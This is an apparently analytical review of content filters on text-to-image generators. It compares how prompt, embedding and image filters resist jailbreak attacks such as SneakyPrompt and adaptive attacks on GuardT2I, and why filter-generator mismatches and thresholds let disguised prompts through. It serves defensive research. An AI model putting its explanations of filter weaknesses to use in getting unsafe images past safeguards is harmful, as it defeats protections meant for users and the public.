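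DALL·E 3's higher bypass rates were measured with different attacks, and DALL·E 3 followed prompts more faithfully than DALL·E 2. A bypass counts only if the image matches the original request, so a better image model can raise the bypass rate even if the filters stay the same. The higher rates therefore don't show that OpenAI's protection had become weaker.

Changes to the service also make the results hard to compare. In *DALL-E API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the API had begun to reject innocent-looking prompts for both DALL·E models. One complaint is weak evidence of a change, but OpenAI could adjust its filters at any time, so each bypass rate applies only to the service as it was when tested.

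### What can outsiders infer?

SneakyPrompt got past DALL·E 2 less often than past the text classifier on Stable Diffusion (57.15% compared with 78.84%). It's tempting to conclude that OpenAI used a similar classifier with a more cautious setting. But the bypass rate combines at least three things:

bypass rate = p × i × m

p is the share of attacked prompts whose disguise gets past the prompt-side filters, i is the share of those prompts whose images also get past the image filters, and m is the share of those images that still have the intended meaning. These invented values show that very different systems can have the same product, p × i × m.

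| Main obstacle | p | i | m | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious text classifier | 57% | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| Strict image filter | 95% | 63% | 95% | 57% |
| Model that rarely draws explicit scenes | 90% | 90% | 70% | 57% |

A tester can estimate m from the images the service returns. Separating p from i is harder, because a plain refusal could come from either kind of filter.

The attack may also have worked less well on DALL·E 2 for a reason unrelated to OpenAI's filters. Yang and colleagues had an exact copy of Stable Diffusion's text encoder but only a substitute for DALL·E 2's, which OpenAI had not released.

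DALL·E 2 probably had more than a keyword list like the one on Stable Diffusion. Both blocked all 200 plain prompts, so that result doesn't distinguish them, but SneakyPrompt got past the list every time. A checker like Stable Diffusion's is also unlikely to have been DALL·E 2's main protection, since three of the six earlier methods got nearly all prompts past that checker and almost none past DALL·E 2.

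DALL·E 2's filters probably included a text classifier, since OpenAI referred to text filters and later used the Moderation API with DALL·E 3. Only tests with harmless prompts can show whether that classifier was conservative. Cheng and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 refused far more harmless prompts on the ChatGPT website than through the API, and suspected that the website used a stricter setting. The website may instead have had an extra layer of filtering because, according to the system card, the two versions sometimes had different safeguards and ChatGPT could refuse requests itself.

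DALL·E 3 filtered some images without refusing the request. When the image classifier detected a sexual image, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer the new picture away from sexual content. The user could receive a harmless picture without learning that a filter had acted. A bypass test would record this as an image that had lost its intended meaning, although an image filter was responsible.

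More informative error messages can help reveal an image filter. Microsoft, which also hosted DALL·E, documented a separate message for when its system had filtered the finished image. Repeating a prompt that previously succeeded can also reveal one, but this is less reliable for DALL·E 3 because ChatGPT could rewrite the same request differently each time.

### GPT Image

OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026. Their successor, GPT Image, first appeared in ChatGPT in March 2025 as "4o image generation". OpenAI released version 2.6 on 4 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Version 2 came out in April 2026 and OpenAI plans to shut it down in February 2027, so outside tests of any one version will soon be out of date.

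OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives separate figures for the prompt layer and the image layer. The prompt layer uses text classifiers to refuse requests before generation. The image layer uses a language model that also accepts images and is trained to reason about content policies. This model checks both the input and the finished picture.

OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to produce unsafe content, and an automated grader judged each image ten times. OpenAI then checked which layers would have caught the images graded unsafe. It did this for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before drawing.

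| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Unsafe images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Unsafe images caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Unsafe images caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe images caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The image layer caught more than the prompt layer in both modes, but in standard mode the prompt layer caught 60 unsafe images that the image layer missed. Another 27 got past both layers. If the layers' mistakes had been independent, that number would have been about 20, so the same requests tended to be hard for both.

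The two modes also show that the number of unsafe images reaching users reveals little about the filters. That number was similar in both modes, even though the filters missed 12.5% of the unsafe images in thinking mode and only 3.9% in standard mode. Thinking mode produced fewer unsafe images in the first place, because OpenAI had trained its model to turn unsafe requests into safe pictures. The requests that still led to unsafe images may have been harder for the filters to recognise.

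These figures aren't comparable to the bypass rates in the attack studies, since OpenAI doesn't describe repeatedly changing each prompt until it passed. They also include no harmless prompts, so they don't show how often either layer blocks those by mistake.

Version 2.5 keeps the same basic arrangement, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the first check as a language model that applies the company's policies, rather than a text classifier. On a set of adversarial prompts, 1.09% of requests to Sunburst, the more precise of version 2.5's two models, gave the user an unsafe image. The figure for version 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%, but the difference could be due to chance. The filters blocked 89.1% of the sexual requests but only 16.3% of the violent ones, because 83.1% of the violent requests produced safe images without any block.

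Developers can see a little more of this system than DALL·E's early testers could. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, a blocked request may come with a note giving the stage of the block (input or output) and a broad category such as violence. This would help a tester separate p from i. But the note doesn't include classifier scores or identify the filter, so a cautious classifier and a language model with strict instructions could produce the same message.

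Developers can also use the `moderation` setting to choose between standard filtering ("auto") and less restrictive filtering ("low"). OpenAI doesn't say whether "low" changes a threshold, switches off a layer or applies a different policy, and the guide gives no block rates for either value.

OpenAI did measure the effect of an extra layer for the first version. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an automated test built from thousands of conversations with outside testers. With filters on prompts and images, 4.5% of results were unsafe and the system refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When OpenAI added refusals by the chat model, the unsafe share fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. The requests came from people trying to defeat the safeguards, so ordinary users would probably see fewer of both errors.

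## Why does the text classifier resist some attacks and not others?

In tests on Stable Diffusion, the share of disguised prompts that got past the Reddit-trained text classifier ranged from under 10% for some altered-word attacks to 94% for figurative language. Four possible explanations have some support: the classifier has more parameters than many other filters, it is stricter, it uses the whole prompt as context, and it doesn't depend on a list of banned concepts.

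### Size

Yang and colleagues concluded from their tests that filters with more parameters are more robust. They wrote that this held on all their measures, for both one-time use and re-use.

| Filter | Parameters counted | Uses CLIP's image encoder | Average queries to bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0 | No | 2.3 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0 | Yes | 9.5 |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 215,618 | Yes | 22.3 |
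| Image classifier | 2,299,203 | No | 17.2 |
| Text classifier | 66,955,010 | No | 19.7 |

The paper's own results contradict this. The CLIP-based classifier took the most queries to bypass, although it has less than a tenth as many parameters as the other image classifier. When attack prompts were re-used, the text classifier stopped none of them, while the much smaller image filters stopped about 30% of attempts.

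The parameter counts are also inconsistent. The checker's 0 and the figure of 215,618 both leave out CLIP's image encoder, a large network that the checker can't work without. But the text classifier's 67 million includes its entire language model, which accounts for all but 592,130 of those parameters.

Yang and colleagues may have meant to count only the parameters that developers trained for the safety task. Fine-tuning normally adjusts all of DistilBERT, whereas the checker uses CLIP unchanged. If so, the table is evidence about safety training rather than size. It also compares only a few filters, which differ in their inputs, training data and thresholds.

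*Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* later compared the classifier with far larger filters. The classifier let through 31% of the study's own disguised prompts. ShieldLM, a safety model about 100 times as large, with seven billion parameters, let through 99%, and GPT-4.1, a general language model from OpenAI, let through 97%.

This comparison may be unfair to the larger filters. In one experiment, the researchers tuned their prompts against ShieldLM and then tried them on the other filters. In another, they say they tuned the prompts against each filter separately. Yet each of the six text filters has the same bypass rate in both experiments, to one decimal place. So the 31% may come from prompts that the researchers never tuned against the classifier.

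The study's re-run of JailFuzzer doesn't have this problem, and the small classifier still resisted best. JailFuzzer got past the classifier on 11.5% of prompts, past ShieldLM on 73.5% and past GPT-4.1 on 95.5%, so more parameters don't guarantee more resistance. Comparing DiffGuard's three versions would be a cleaner test of size, because they differ in size but share their training data.

### Caution

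A high block rate on plain prompts can't explain the classifier's resistance. In Yang and colleagues' test, the keyword list blocked all 200 plain prompts but let through a disguised version of every one.

Caution is still a possible explanation, however, because a filter can block every plainly unsafe prompt without being strict about doubtful ones. In Jin and colleagues' benchmark, a similar list blocked only 1.6% of harmless prompts.

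Some evidence suggests that the text classifier is stricter than other filters on doubtful prompts. In the study that tested ShieldLM and GPT-4.1, it blocked 52.8% of the often harmless-sounding prompts taken from Schramowski's collection, while the five other text filters blocked between 8.0% and 19.0%. Jin and colleagues' labelers judged more than a third of the full collection safe or irrelevant, so some of the classifier's extra blocks were probably mistakes. But the filter study doesn't separate the safe prompts from the unsafe ones, so all of the extra blocks could have been correct.

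A stricter filter can resist attacks better by scoring unsafe prompts further above its blocking threshold. Yang and colleagues rescaled each filter's scores so that the filter blocks anything above 0.5, then averaged the scores over the prompts.

| Filter | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Text classifier | 0.976 | 0.482 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.546 | 0.441 |

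The checker's average for plain prompts was barely above the threshold, so an attack only needed to change the image slightly. The classifier's average was much higher.

The disguised prompts scored only just below the classifier's threshold of 0.5. If the average of 0.482 covers only prompts that passed, fewer than 18% of them can have scored below 0.4, because a larger share would have pulled the average below 0.482. A threshold of 0.4 would then have blocked at least 82% of these prompts. The final bypass rate would have fallen by less, because the attack would have kept searching. Still, a host could probably have made the same classifier harder to bypass by lowering the threshold.

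The keyword list had the highest possible score on plain prompts but was the easiest filter to bypass. A high score on plain prompts offers little protection if one change can reduce it to zero. DiffGuard's results in Jin and colleagues' benchmark also showed that a filter doesn't need to be cautious to stop altered words.

### Context

A text classifier combines evidence from the whole prompt. As a simplified example, suppose a prompt describes a gory battlefield and the classifier's log-odds are the sum of a starting value of −1.0 and contributions from three words: 2.0 for "corpses", 1.2 for "wounds" and 0.8 for "screaming".

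| Version of the prompt | Log-odds | Probability of being unsafe | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 3.0 | 0.95 | Blocked |
| Strongest word neutralised | −1.0 + 0 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.73 | Blocked |
| Whole prompt reworded | −1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.4 | 0.40 | Passes |

A keyword list that contained only "corpses" would let the second version through, but the classifier still blocks it because the other two words are enough evidence. Rewording the whole prompt weakens all the evidence at once, so the third version passes. A real classifier doesn't simply add up words, since attention lets each word change the effect of the others, but it should still be strong against altered words and weak against rewording that sounds harmless.

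Perplexity measurements support the first part. Dong and colleagues found that prompts from Yang and colleagues' altered-word attack had an average perplexity of 390 against the keyword list and 1,147 against the text classifier, so the attack apparently had to distort prompts much more to get past the classifier. Dong and colleagues' own fluent prompts were at least as natural against the classifier as against the list.

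The study with the larger filters tests both parts. The table gives the range of bypass rates for three attacks of each class. Detoxify is a toxicity classifier built on BERT, and DeepSeek-V3 is a large general language model.

| Filter | Altered words | Fluent rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 70.0–97.0% | 81.0–99.0% |
| Text classifier | 8.5–17.5% | 11.5–31.0% |
| Detoxify | 5.5–62.1% | 95.0–99.0% |
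| ShieldLM | 8.9–26.0% | 73.5–99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.5–25.5% | 70.8–83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.5–54.5% | 79.2–97.0% |

For Detoxify and the three language models, even the least successful fluent attack had a higher bypass rate than the most successful altered-word attack. The context explanation predicts this, although one of the fluent attacks seems to have used only 24 prompts against the language models. A 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues similarly reports that safeguards in general, including those that change the image model, work better when a prompt contains explicit words than when it avoids them.

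The Reddit-trained classifier fits this pattern less well. Fluent rewording got past it somewhat more often than altered words did, but the ranges overlap, and it stopped far more fluent prompts than the other filters did. It may stop more of them because it is strict, and a reworded prompt can sound mild but still resemble text it blocks. Figurative language may remove more of that resemblance, which would explain why 94% of figurative prompts passed in a separate study.

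Dong and colleagues' original results fit this account less well, because at least 82% of their fluent prompts got past the same classifier. They also tried an attack designed for chatbots, which got 58% of prompts past the keyword list and 51% past the classifier. Context is a good explanation for why the classifier does better than a keyword list when an attack changes single words, but it doesn't predict how many fluently reworded prompts will pass.

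### Coverage

A concept filter covers a region around each concept on its list. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, so each prompt is a point on a map. The concept "nudity" is at (0, 0), "gore" is at (4, 0), and the filter blocks any prompt within 1.5 of either point. A text classifier instead divides the map with a single boundary, here blocking every prompt whose second number is above −0.5.

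| Prompt | Position | Distance to nearest concept | Concept filter | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, close to "nudity" | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Unsafe, between the concepts | (2, 0) | 2.00 | Passes | Blocked |
| Unsafe, beyond "gore" | (6, 2) | 2.83 | Passes | Blocked |
| Unsafe, in unfamiliar wording | (3, −2) | 2.24 | Passes | Passes |
| Harmless, close to "nudity" | (1, −1) | 1.41 | Blocked | Passes |
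| Harmless, unlike the training data | (8, 3) | 5.00 | Passes | Blocked |

The concept filter misses unsafe prompts between and beyond its two regions. The host could enlarge the regions, but a radius that reached the prompt at (6, 2) would also block many more harmless prompts. Adding a concept at (2, 0) would cover the gap between the regions but not the areas beyond them.

The classifier's boundary has no such gaps, but the classifier assigns every prompt to one side or the other, even prompts unlike anything in its training data. This lets it block unfamiliar unsafe prompts but also makes it block unfamiliar harmless ones. Real boundaries can be curved, and concept filters usually compare angles instead of distances, but neither changes this contrast.

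An unsafe meaning can also fall outside every listed region because it comes from a combination of harmless concepts. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) examines this with 5,800 prompts that combine concepts and 11,600 that contain only one. With the single-concept prompts, researchers can check whether each concept is harmless on its own.

The measurements fit this explanation. Stable Diffusion's checker misses violence, and Latent Guard became much less accurate with only half its concept list. Classifiers also have gaps, but these depend on their training data.

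Yang and colleagues got past Stable Diffusion's checker every time with prompts that were mainly sexual. That is the subject the checker does cover, so missing subjects can't explain their success. The more likely problem is the embedding space, where unsafe material doesn't reliably lie close to the right concepts.

Liu and colleagues found this problem with prompts. When they plotted CLIP's embeddings, safe and unsafe prompts were mixed together. They also tested whether closeness to the banned concepts in CLIP's space could separate Schramowski's prompts from ordinary captions, and the AUROC was only 29.9%. In about 70% of pairs, the harmless caption was closer to a banned concept than the supposedly unsafe prompt. Their trained layer raised the AUROC to 74.9%. In a separate test, the closest concept in the trained space was the correct one for 93.1% of unsafe prompts.

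Training can therefore improve a concept filter without changing its basic rule. *Espresso* (2024) applies the same idea to finished images. Its developers considered plain CLIP insufficient, so they fine-tuned it to move unacceptable concepts away from acceptable ones. Stable Diffusion's checker is weak partly because it uses CLIP without such training, and this weakness isn't inherent in concept filters.

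### When the filter and generator disagree

Another weakness of prompt-side filters is that they classify a prompt without information about what the generator will produce from it. The text classifier processes prompts with DistilBERT, while early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder. The two models were trained on different data, so the same change in wording can affect them differently.

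In Yang and colleagues' test, a disguised prompt succeeds only if it passes the filter and still produces an image that matches the original prompt. Whether it passes depends on the filter's model, while the image depends on the generator's. If both models interpreted every prompt the same way, a change that got a prompt past the filter would usually make the image safe too. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls the difference between their interpretations the "Filter-Generator Discrepancy" and shows that attacks can exploit it.

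Disguising the prompts cut the text classifier's average score by about half, from 0.976 to 0.482. The average similarity between the image and the original prompt fell by only about 10%, from 0.298 to 0.267. These averages partly reflect the conditions for success, but the attack met both conditions for 79% of the prompts, so the two models must often have given conflicting results. The similarity of 0.267 was barely above the minimum of 0.26 and was the lowest for any of the five filters, which is consistent with the FID scores.

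Each filter differs from the generator in its own way, so which filter is harder to bypass can depend on the attack. Li and colleagues compared a DistilBERT classifier with ShieldGemma, a filter built on a language model. One attack got past the classifier for 3% of prompts and past ShieldGemma for 32%. Another got past the classifier for 61% and past ShieldGemma for 37%. Results from a single attack are therefore weak evidence that one kind of filter is generally harder to bypass.

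An image filter avoids this mismatch because it examines the generated image. Some prompt filters are designed to reduce the mismatch by using the generator's own encoder.

### How to separate the explanations

A controlled experiment would change only the decision rule. Researchers would train two filters on the same prompts with the same unchanged encoder. One would give each prompt a single probability of being unsafe, and the other would compare the prompt with a list of concepts. They would then set the thresholds so that both filters blocked, say, 2% of the same harmless prompts. They would run altered-word and fluent attacks against each filter with the same query limit, and count the prompts that passed and still produced an unsafe image.

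| Main cause of the classifier's advantage | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Size | The advantage disappears because the filters are about equally large |
| Caution | The advantage disappears because the false positive rates are equal |
| Context | Both filters do better against altered words than against fluent rewording |
| Coverage | The classifier keeps its advantage, mainly on subjects missing from the list |

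The encoder's size and the filter's caution could each explain the result, so separating their effects would require one test that changes only the encoder's size and another that changes only the threshold. These tests would also need larger samples than the early studies used. Reliably detecting a difference between bypass rates of 70% and 80% takes about 300 prompts per filter if each filter gets different prompts. Measuring a false positive rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 harmless prompts.

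The closest test found so far is Liu and colleagues' comparison of Latent Guard, a concept filter, with a text classifier that used the same encoder and training data. Latent Guard was about five percentage points more accurate, the opposite of what the attack studies would suggest. But Liu and colleagues didn't match the false positive rates, which can't be calculated from accuracy alone. On a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the classifier's 73.7% accuracy could mean it blocked 52.4% of the unsafe prompts and 5% of the safe ones, or 87.4% and 40%. The researchers also chose Latent Guard's threshold separately for each dataset, which would have put the classifier at a disadvantage if its threshold was fixed.

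Liu and colleagues didn't report attacks on the classifier either. They already had both filters and a set of disguised prompts, so they could have matched the false positive rates and run those prompts through the classifier with little extra work.

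## Does a filter hold up better if it reads what the generator reads?

A prompt-side filter can avoid part of the mismatch by checking the generator's own text embedding. To get an explicit picture, an attacker has to give the generator an embedding with an explicit meaning, and a filter that checks the same embedding should detect that meaning however odd the wording is. Latent Guard already works this way, but in the figurative-language study by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it did much worse than the DistilBERT classifier against the six older attacks. A filter therefore also needs a good method for judging the embedding.

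### Translating the embedding back into words

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from SneakyPrompt's, presents a filter that turns the embedding back into a sentence. A language model receives the prompt's CLIP embedding through extra attention layers and writes out the text that the embedding seems to represent. Its training used 10 million captions from the web. For each caption, the text encoder produced an embedding e, and the model learned to reproduce the caption's tokens y₁, y₂ and so on by reducing

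Loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, e)

This approach needs no safety labels or attack prompts. The developers left explicit captions in the data so that the model would learn the captions' vocabulary.

The program then blocks the prompt if the translation contains any of 25 listed words, or if a second model rates the translation as too different from the original prompt. "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" came back unchanged, with a similarity of 1.00. In the paper's examples of disguised sexual prompts, the similarity was 0.37 or less.

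Most of GuardT2I's performance comes from the second check, which measures similarity. Averaged over four sets of attack prompts, the AUROC was 59.7% for the word list alone, 94.6% for the similarity check alone and 95.6% for both. GuardT2I therefore mainly detects disguised prompts, whose wording doesn't match what the generator receives. A plainly worded unsafe prompt has no such mismatch, so only the word list can stop it. Almost all of the list's 25 words are sexual, so a plain description of gore could pass both checks unless the host extends the list.

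Yang, Gao and colleagues compared GuardT2I with other filters by setting each one to catch 95% of the attack prompts and measuring how many harmless prompts it blocked. Because every filter catches the same share of attacks, none can gain an advantage just by being stricter.

| Harmless prompts blocked at 95% detection | SneakyPrompt's prompts | Schramowski's prompts | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
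| GuardT2I | 6.5% | 35.0% | 19.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 4.4% | 59.1% | 27.6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 19.8% | 95.6% | 49.6% |
| Detoxify | 51.6% | 79.2% | 54.4% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 61.5% | 98.3% | 62.7% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 84.6% | 94.5% | 79.3% |

GuardT2I had the best average, but it came first on only three of the six sets, and it blocked 19% of harmless prompts, which few hosts would accept. The DistilBERT classifier came last by a wide margin. It did far better in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, so its rank evidently depends heavily on the choice of prompts.

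The paper also reports that when GuardT2I's threshold allowed 5% false positives, attacks for sexual content succeeded an average of 11.7% of the time, compared with 62% to 72% against three methods that suppress concepts inside the image model. It doesn't report this rate for the moderation services or the DistilBERT classifier.

An independent test by Zhang, Wang and colleagues was less favourable to GuardT2I. Its bypass rates for the six older attacks ranged higher than the DistilBERT classifier's, and the two were almost equally weak against figurative language. A figurative prompt is fluent English, so the language model may reproduce it, and the similarity check would then detect no difference.

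### An attacker who knows the filter

Ready-made attack prompts are a limited test because researchers made them against other defences. *AEIOU* (2024), a paper on another embedding-based defence, points out that robustness to one family of attacks need not carry over to another. A harder test is an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and targets it directly.

Yang, Gao and colleagues ran such a test by giving an automated attack full access to both the generator and GuardT2I. They tried the attack on 100 prompts, varying how much emphasis it put on getting past the filter. The table shows three of the six settings.

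| Emphasis on the filter | Prompts that passed | Share of those that gave an unsafe image | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 36.0% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 25.8% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 12.7% | 9% |

As the attack concentrated more on the filter, more prompts passed, but fewer of them still produced an unsafe image. This is expected if the filter and the generator interpret a prompt in the same way. An attacker can often change a separate text classifier's verdict without changing the picture much, whereas a change that makes GuardT2I's translation look harmless tends to make the picture harmless too.

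Doubling the length of the search, to about half an hour per prompt, raised the attacker's highest success rate to 24%. The real rates may be higher, because the researchers used Stable Diffusion's built-in checker to decide which images were unsafe, and that checker misses some explicit pictures. They tested no other filter against this attacker. For comparison, the paper cites a success rate above 85% against the built-in checker, but that figure comes from an earlier study.

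*SafeGuider* (2025) reports a different kind of adaptive test on its own prompt-side filter, which relies on the embedding of the marker that ends each prompt. Its developers got past the filter by directly replacing that embedding with one from a harmless prompt, but they could not turn the altered embedding back into a valid prompt. Such filters can therefore have blind spots in embedding space that a user who can only type text into a hosted service can't exploit.

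### Small networks on the embedding

Classifying an embedding directly takes less compute than translating it, which requires a language model of several hundred million parameters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) classify embeddings directly in *InGuard* for five recent generators, most of which use language models of four to eight billion parameters as text encoders instead of CLIP. InGuard averages the embeddings of a prompt's tokens into a single list of numbers. A network with 6 to 16 million parameters then assigns the prompt a level from 0 to 5 for sexual content, another for gore, and a category for copyrighted characters.

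One model wrote the training prompts by describing real images, and another labelled their risk levels. InGuard blocks a prompt at sexual level 5, or at a gore level from 2 to 5, depending on the generator. It modifies the embeddings of less risky prompts and leaves the rest unchanged.

The InGuard paper compares the network with two classifiers that predict the same levels from separate, smaller encoders, mE5 and mBERT. The ranges cover the five generators.

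| | InGuard's network | mE5 | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level for sexual content | 93.0–93.8% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| Correct level for gore | 95.2–95.8% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| Unsafe images whose prompts it flagged | 95.1–98.8% | 93.4–97.6% | 92.6–96.1% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.8–6.6% | 8.0% | 13.1% |

For every generator, InGuard's network caught more of the unsafe images and flagged fewer harmless prompts. So although the researchers did not match the false positive rates, a greater tendency to flag prompts can't explain its lead.

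The size of the encoder might explain InGuard's higher accuracy. mE5 has 278 million parameters, a small fraction of what the generators' encoders have, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger separate model could also be more accurate, though it would need more computing power. Researchers could test whether sharing an embedding matters by screening one generator's prompts with another generator's encoder. The tests also include no attacks on the filter, so they measure accuracy on ordinary risky prompts, not resistance to bypassing. Wang and colleagues leave robustness to adversarial rewriting for future work.

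Even the generator's own embedding doesn't fully determine what the image will show. InGuard's network flagged 35% to 47% of the requests that produced a safe image without a filter. Many of these requests were for risky content, but the generator happened to produce something milder.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, combine a concept filter with a text classifier. Their system stores the embeddings of many labelled prompts, both harmful and harmless, and handles a new prompt in four steps:

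1. A small network converts the prompt's CLIP embedding into a new embedding, in a space where harmful and harmless prompts lie further apart.
2. The program finds the 11 closest harmful examples and the 11 closest harmless ones.
3. It combines the cosine similarities into one closeness score for each group.
4. A second small network turns the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, where higher means safer, and the program flags the prompt if the number is below 0.05.

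A single close match can't decide the outcome, as it can in Stable Diffusion's checker. In one example from the paper, a harmless prompt contained a suggestive word, which made its nearest stored concept an explicit one. The other neighbours outweighed that match, and the system left the prompt alone.

The design also tests whether comparing embeddings is inherently weak. When the researchers removed the first network and compared plain CLIP embeddings, the system eliminated 83.2% of visible nudity, down from 92.8%. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' results for Latent Guard and supports Espresso's approach of fine-tuning CLIP first.

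Disciplined Diffusion generates the picture even when a prompt is flagged, then blurs the regions that contribute most to the harmful meaning. On four sets of prompts, this removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that a detector found in unprotected images, compared with 71% to 75% for Stable Diffusion's checker.

These results need caution because other figures in the paper conflict with them. For one set of SneakyPrompt's prompts, the main comparison gives 99.5% and a later experiment gives 92.8%. In that later experiment, blocking every flagged prompt removed only 74.5% of the nudity. Elsewhere in the paper, the system flags 99% of SneakyPrompt's prompts, and blocking that many should remove nearly all of it. After blurring, Stable Diffusion's checker still classified 18% to 20% of the outputs for these prompts as harmful.

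The evaluation used only published attack prompts, none of them written for this system. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that blurring removes the clear refusal that automated searches depend on. But an attacker could still use a blurred patch as a signal, and only an adaptive test could show how much removing the refusal helps. The evaluation also lacks a false positive rate. Images generated from harmless captions matched them almost as well as before (an average CLIP score of 24.45, compared with 24.56), which suggests little overall damage but doesn't show how many harmless images the system blurred.

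### Cleaning the embedding

A host can also change the embedding before the generator uses it, so that the user still gets a picture. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called Embedding Sanitizer, which sits directly after the text encoder, gives each token a harmfulness score and alters the high-scoring tokens most. In the paper's example, "A person in a birthday suit", "suit" gets a high score and the other words get low ones. A keyword list could hardly ban "suit", but the embedding for that token also reflects the word "birthday" before it.

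The training data consists of artificial pairs such as "A nude person" and "A dressed person". If S is the sanitizer, e_u the embedding of the unsafe prompt and e_s that of its safe partner, training reduces the average squared difference between their entries:

Loss = mean of (S(e_u) − e_s)²

The sanitizer thus learns to turn one meaning into the other without images. The developers choose which words to replace and rely on the embedding space to generalize the replacements to synonyms.

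Qiu and colleagues report that the sanitizer was more robust than eleven other safeguards on five sets of prompts. They assume an attacker who builds prompts on a separate open-source generator and then submits them to the protected service. This is realistic for a hosted service, but it's an easier test than GuardT2I's because the attacker doesn't have the sanitizer to practise on. False positives here are unwanted changes to harmless pictures. A host can adjust the strength of the cleaning, for example by raising it for users with many violations.

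InGuard does something similar with its middle group of prompts. For each token, it calculates a second embedding, p̂, from which it has removed the directions of listed concepts, and mixes it with the original embedding p:

new embedding = (1 − γ)p + γp̂

γ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the token's estimated contribution to the risk. The list contains 13 sexual concepts, 11 concerning gore, and the English and Chinese names of five cartoon characters, so this step could have the same gaps in coverage as a concept filter. Depending on the generator, it made 30% to 68% of the unsafe pictures safe and noticeably altered 1% to 8% of the harmless ones among the prompts it handled.

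### Checking the picture as well

Because the embedding leaves the picture partly open, InGuard adds a second check during generation. Its five generators start from noise and follow a predicted direction v towards the finished image. If t is the progress from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished), the program can estimate the end result at any point:

estimated final grid = current grid + (1 − t)v

For a cell with a current value of 0.2, a predicted direction of 1.0 and t = 0.4, the estimate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.8. A classifier examines this estimate when 44% to 50% of the steps are complete. If it finds a problem, the host skips the remaining steps. The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.3 to 1.7 points below that of a similar classifier on finished images.

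Much of the system's protection seems to come from the second check. On HunyuanImage-2.1, one of the five generators, modifying the embedding made only 30% of the unsafe pictures safe, yet 97.9% of all requests to the complete system ended safely, counting blocked requests as safe. Outright blocking and the check during generation must have stopped most of the rest.

Wang and colleagues also tested the conventional combination of a prompt classifier and a classifier for finished images.

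| Range over five generators | No filter | Conventional combination | InGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that ended safely | 44.3–56.7% | 97.0–98.8% | 97.9–98.8% |
| Harmless requests blocked or altered | – | 9.3–10.6% | 2.6–4.5% |

The two combinations are about equally safe, and InGuard's main advantage is that it interferes with fewer harmless requests. Part of that advantage comes from the rules rather than the embedding, because the conventional system blocks prompts at sexual level 3 and above, while InGuard blocks them only at level 5 and tries to modify the others.

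Two checks catch more than one, but their false positives add up as well. If the prompt check wrongly blocks a share F_p of harmless requests and the image check a share F_i, and their mistakes are independent, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − F_p)(1 − F_i)

If one filter blocks 2% of harmless requests and another blocks 3%, a host using both blocks 4.9%. A fair comparison would allow a single filter to block 4.9% too.

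How much the second check adds depends on what it can recognise. GPT Image's image layer caught most of the unsafe images that its prompt layer missed. But in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' test, adding an image classifier to the DistilBERT classifier made no difference against figurative prompts.
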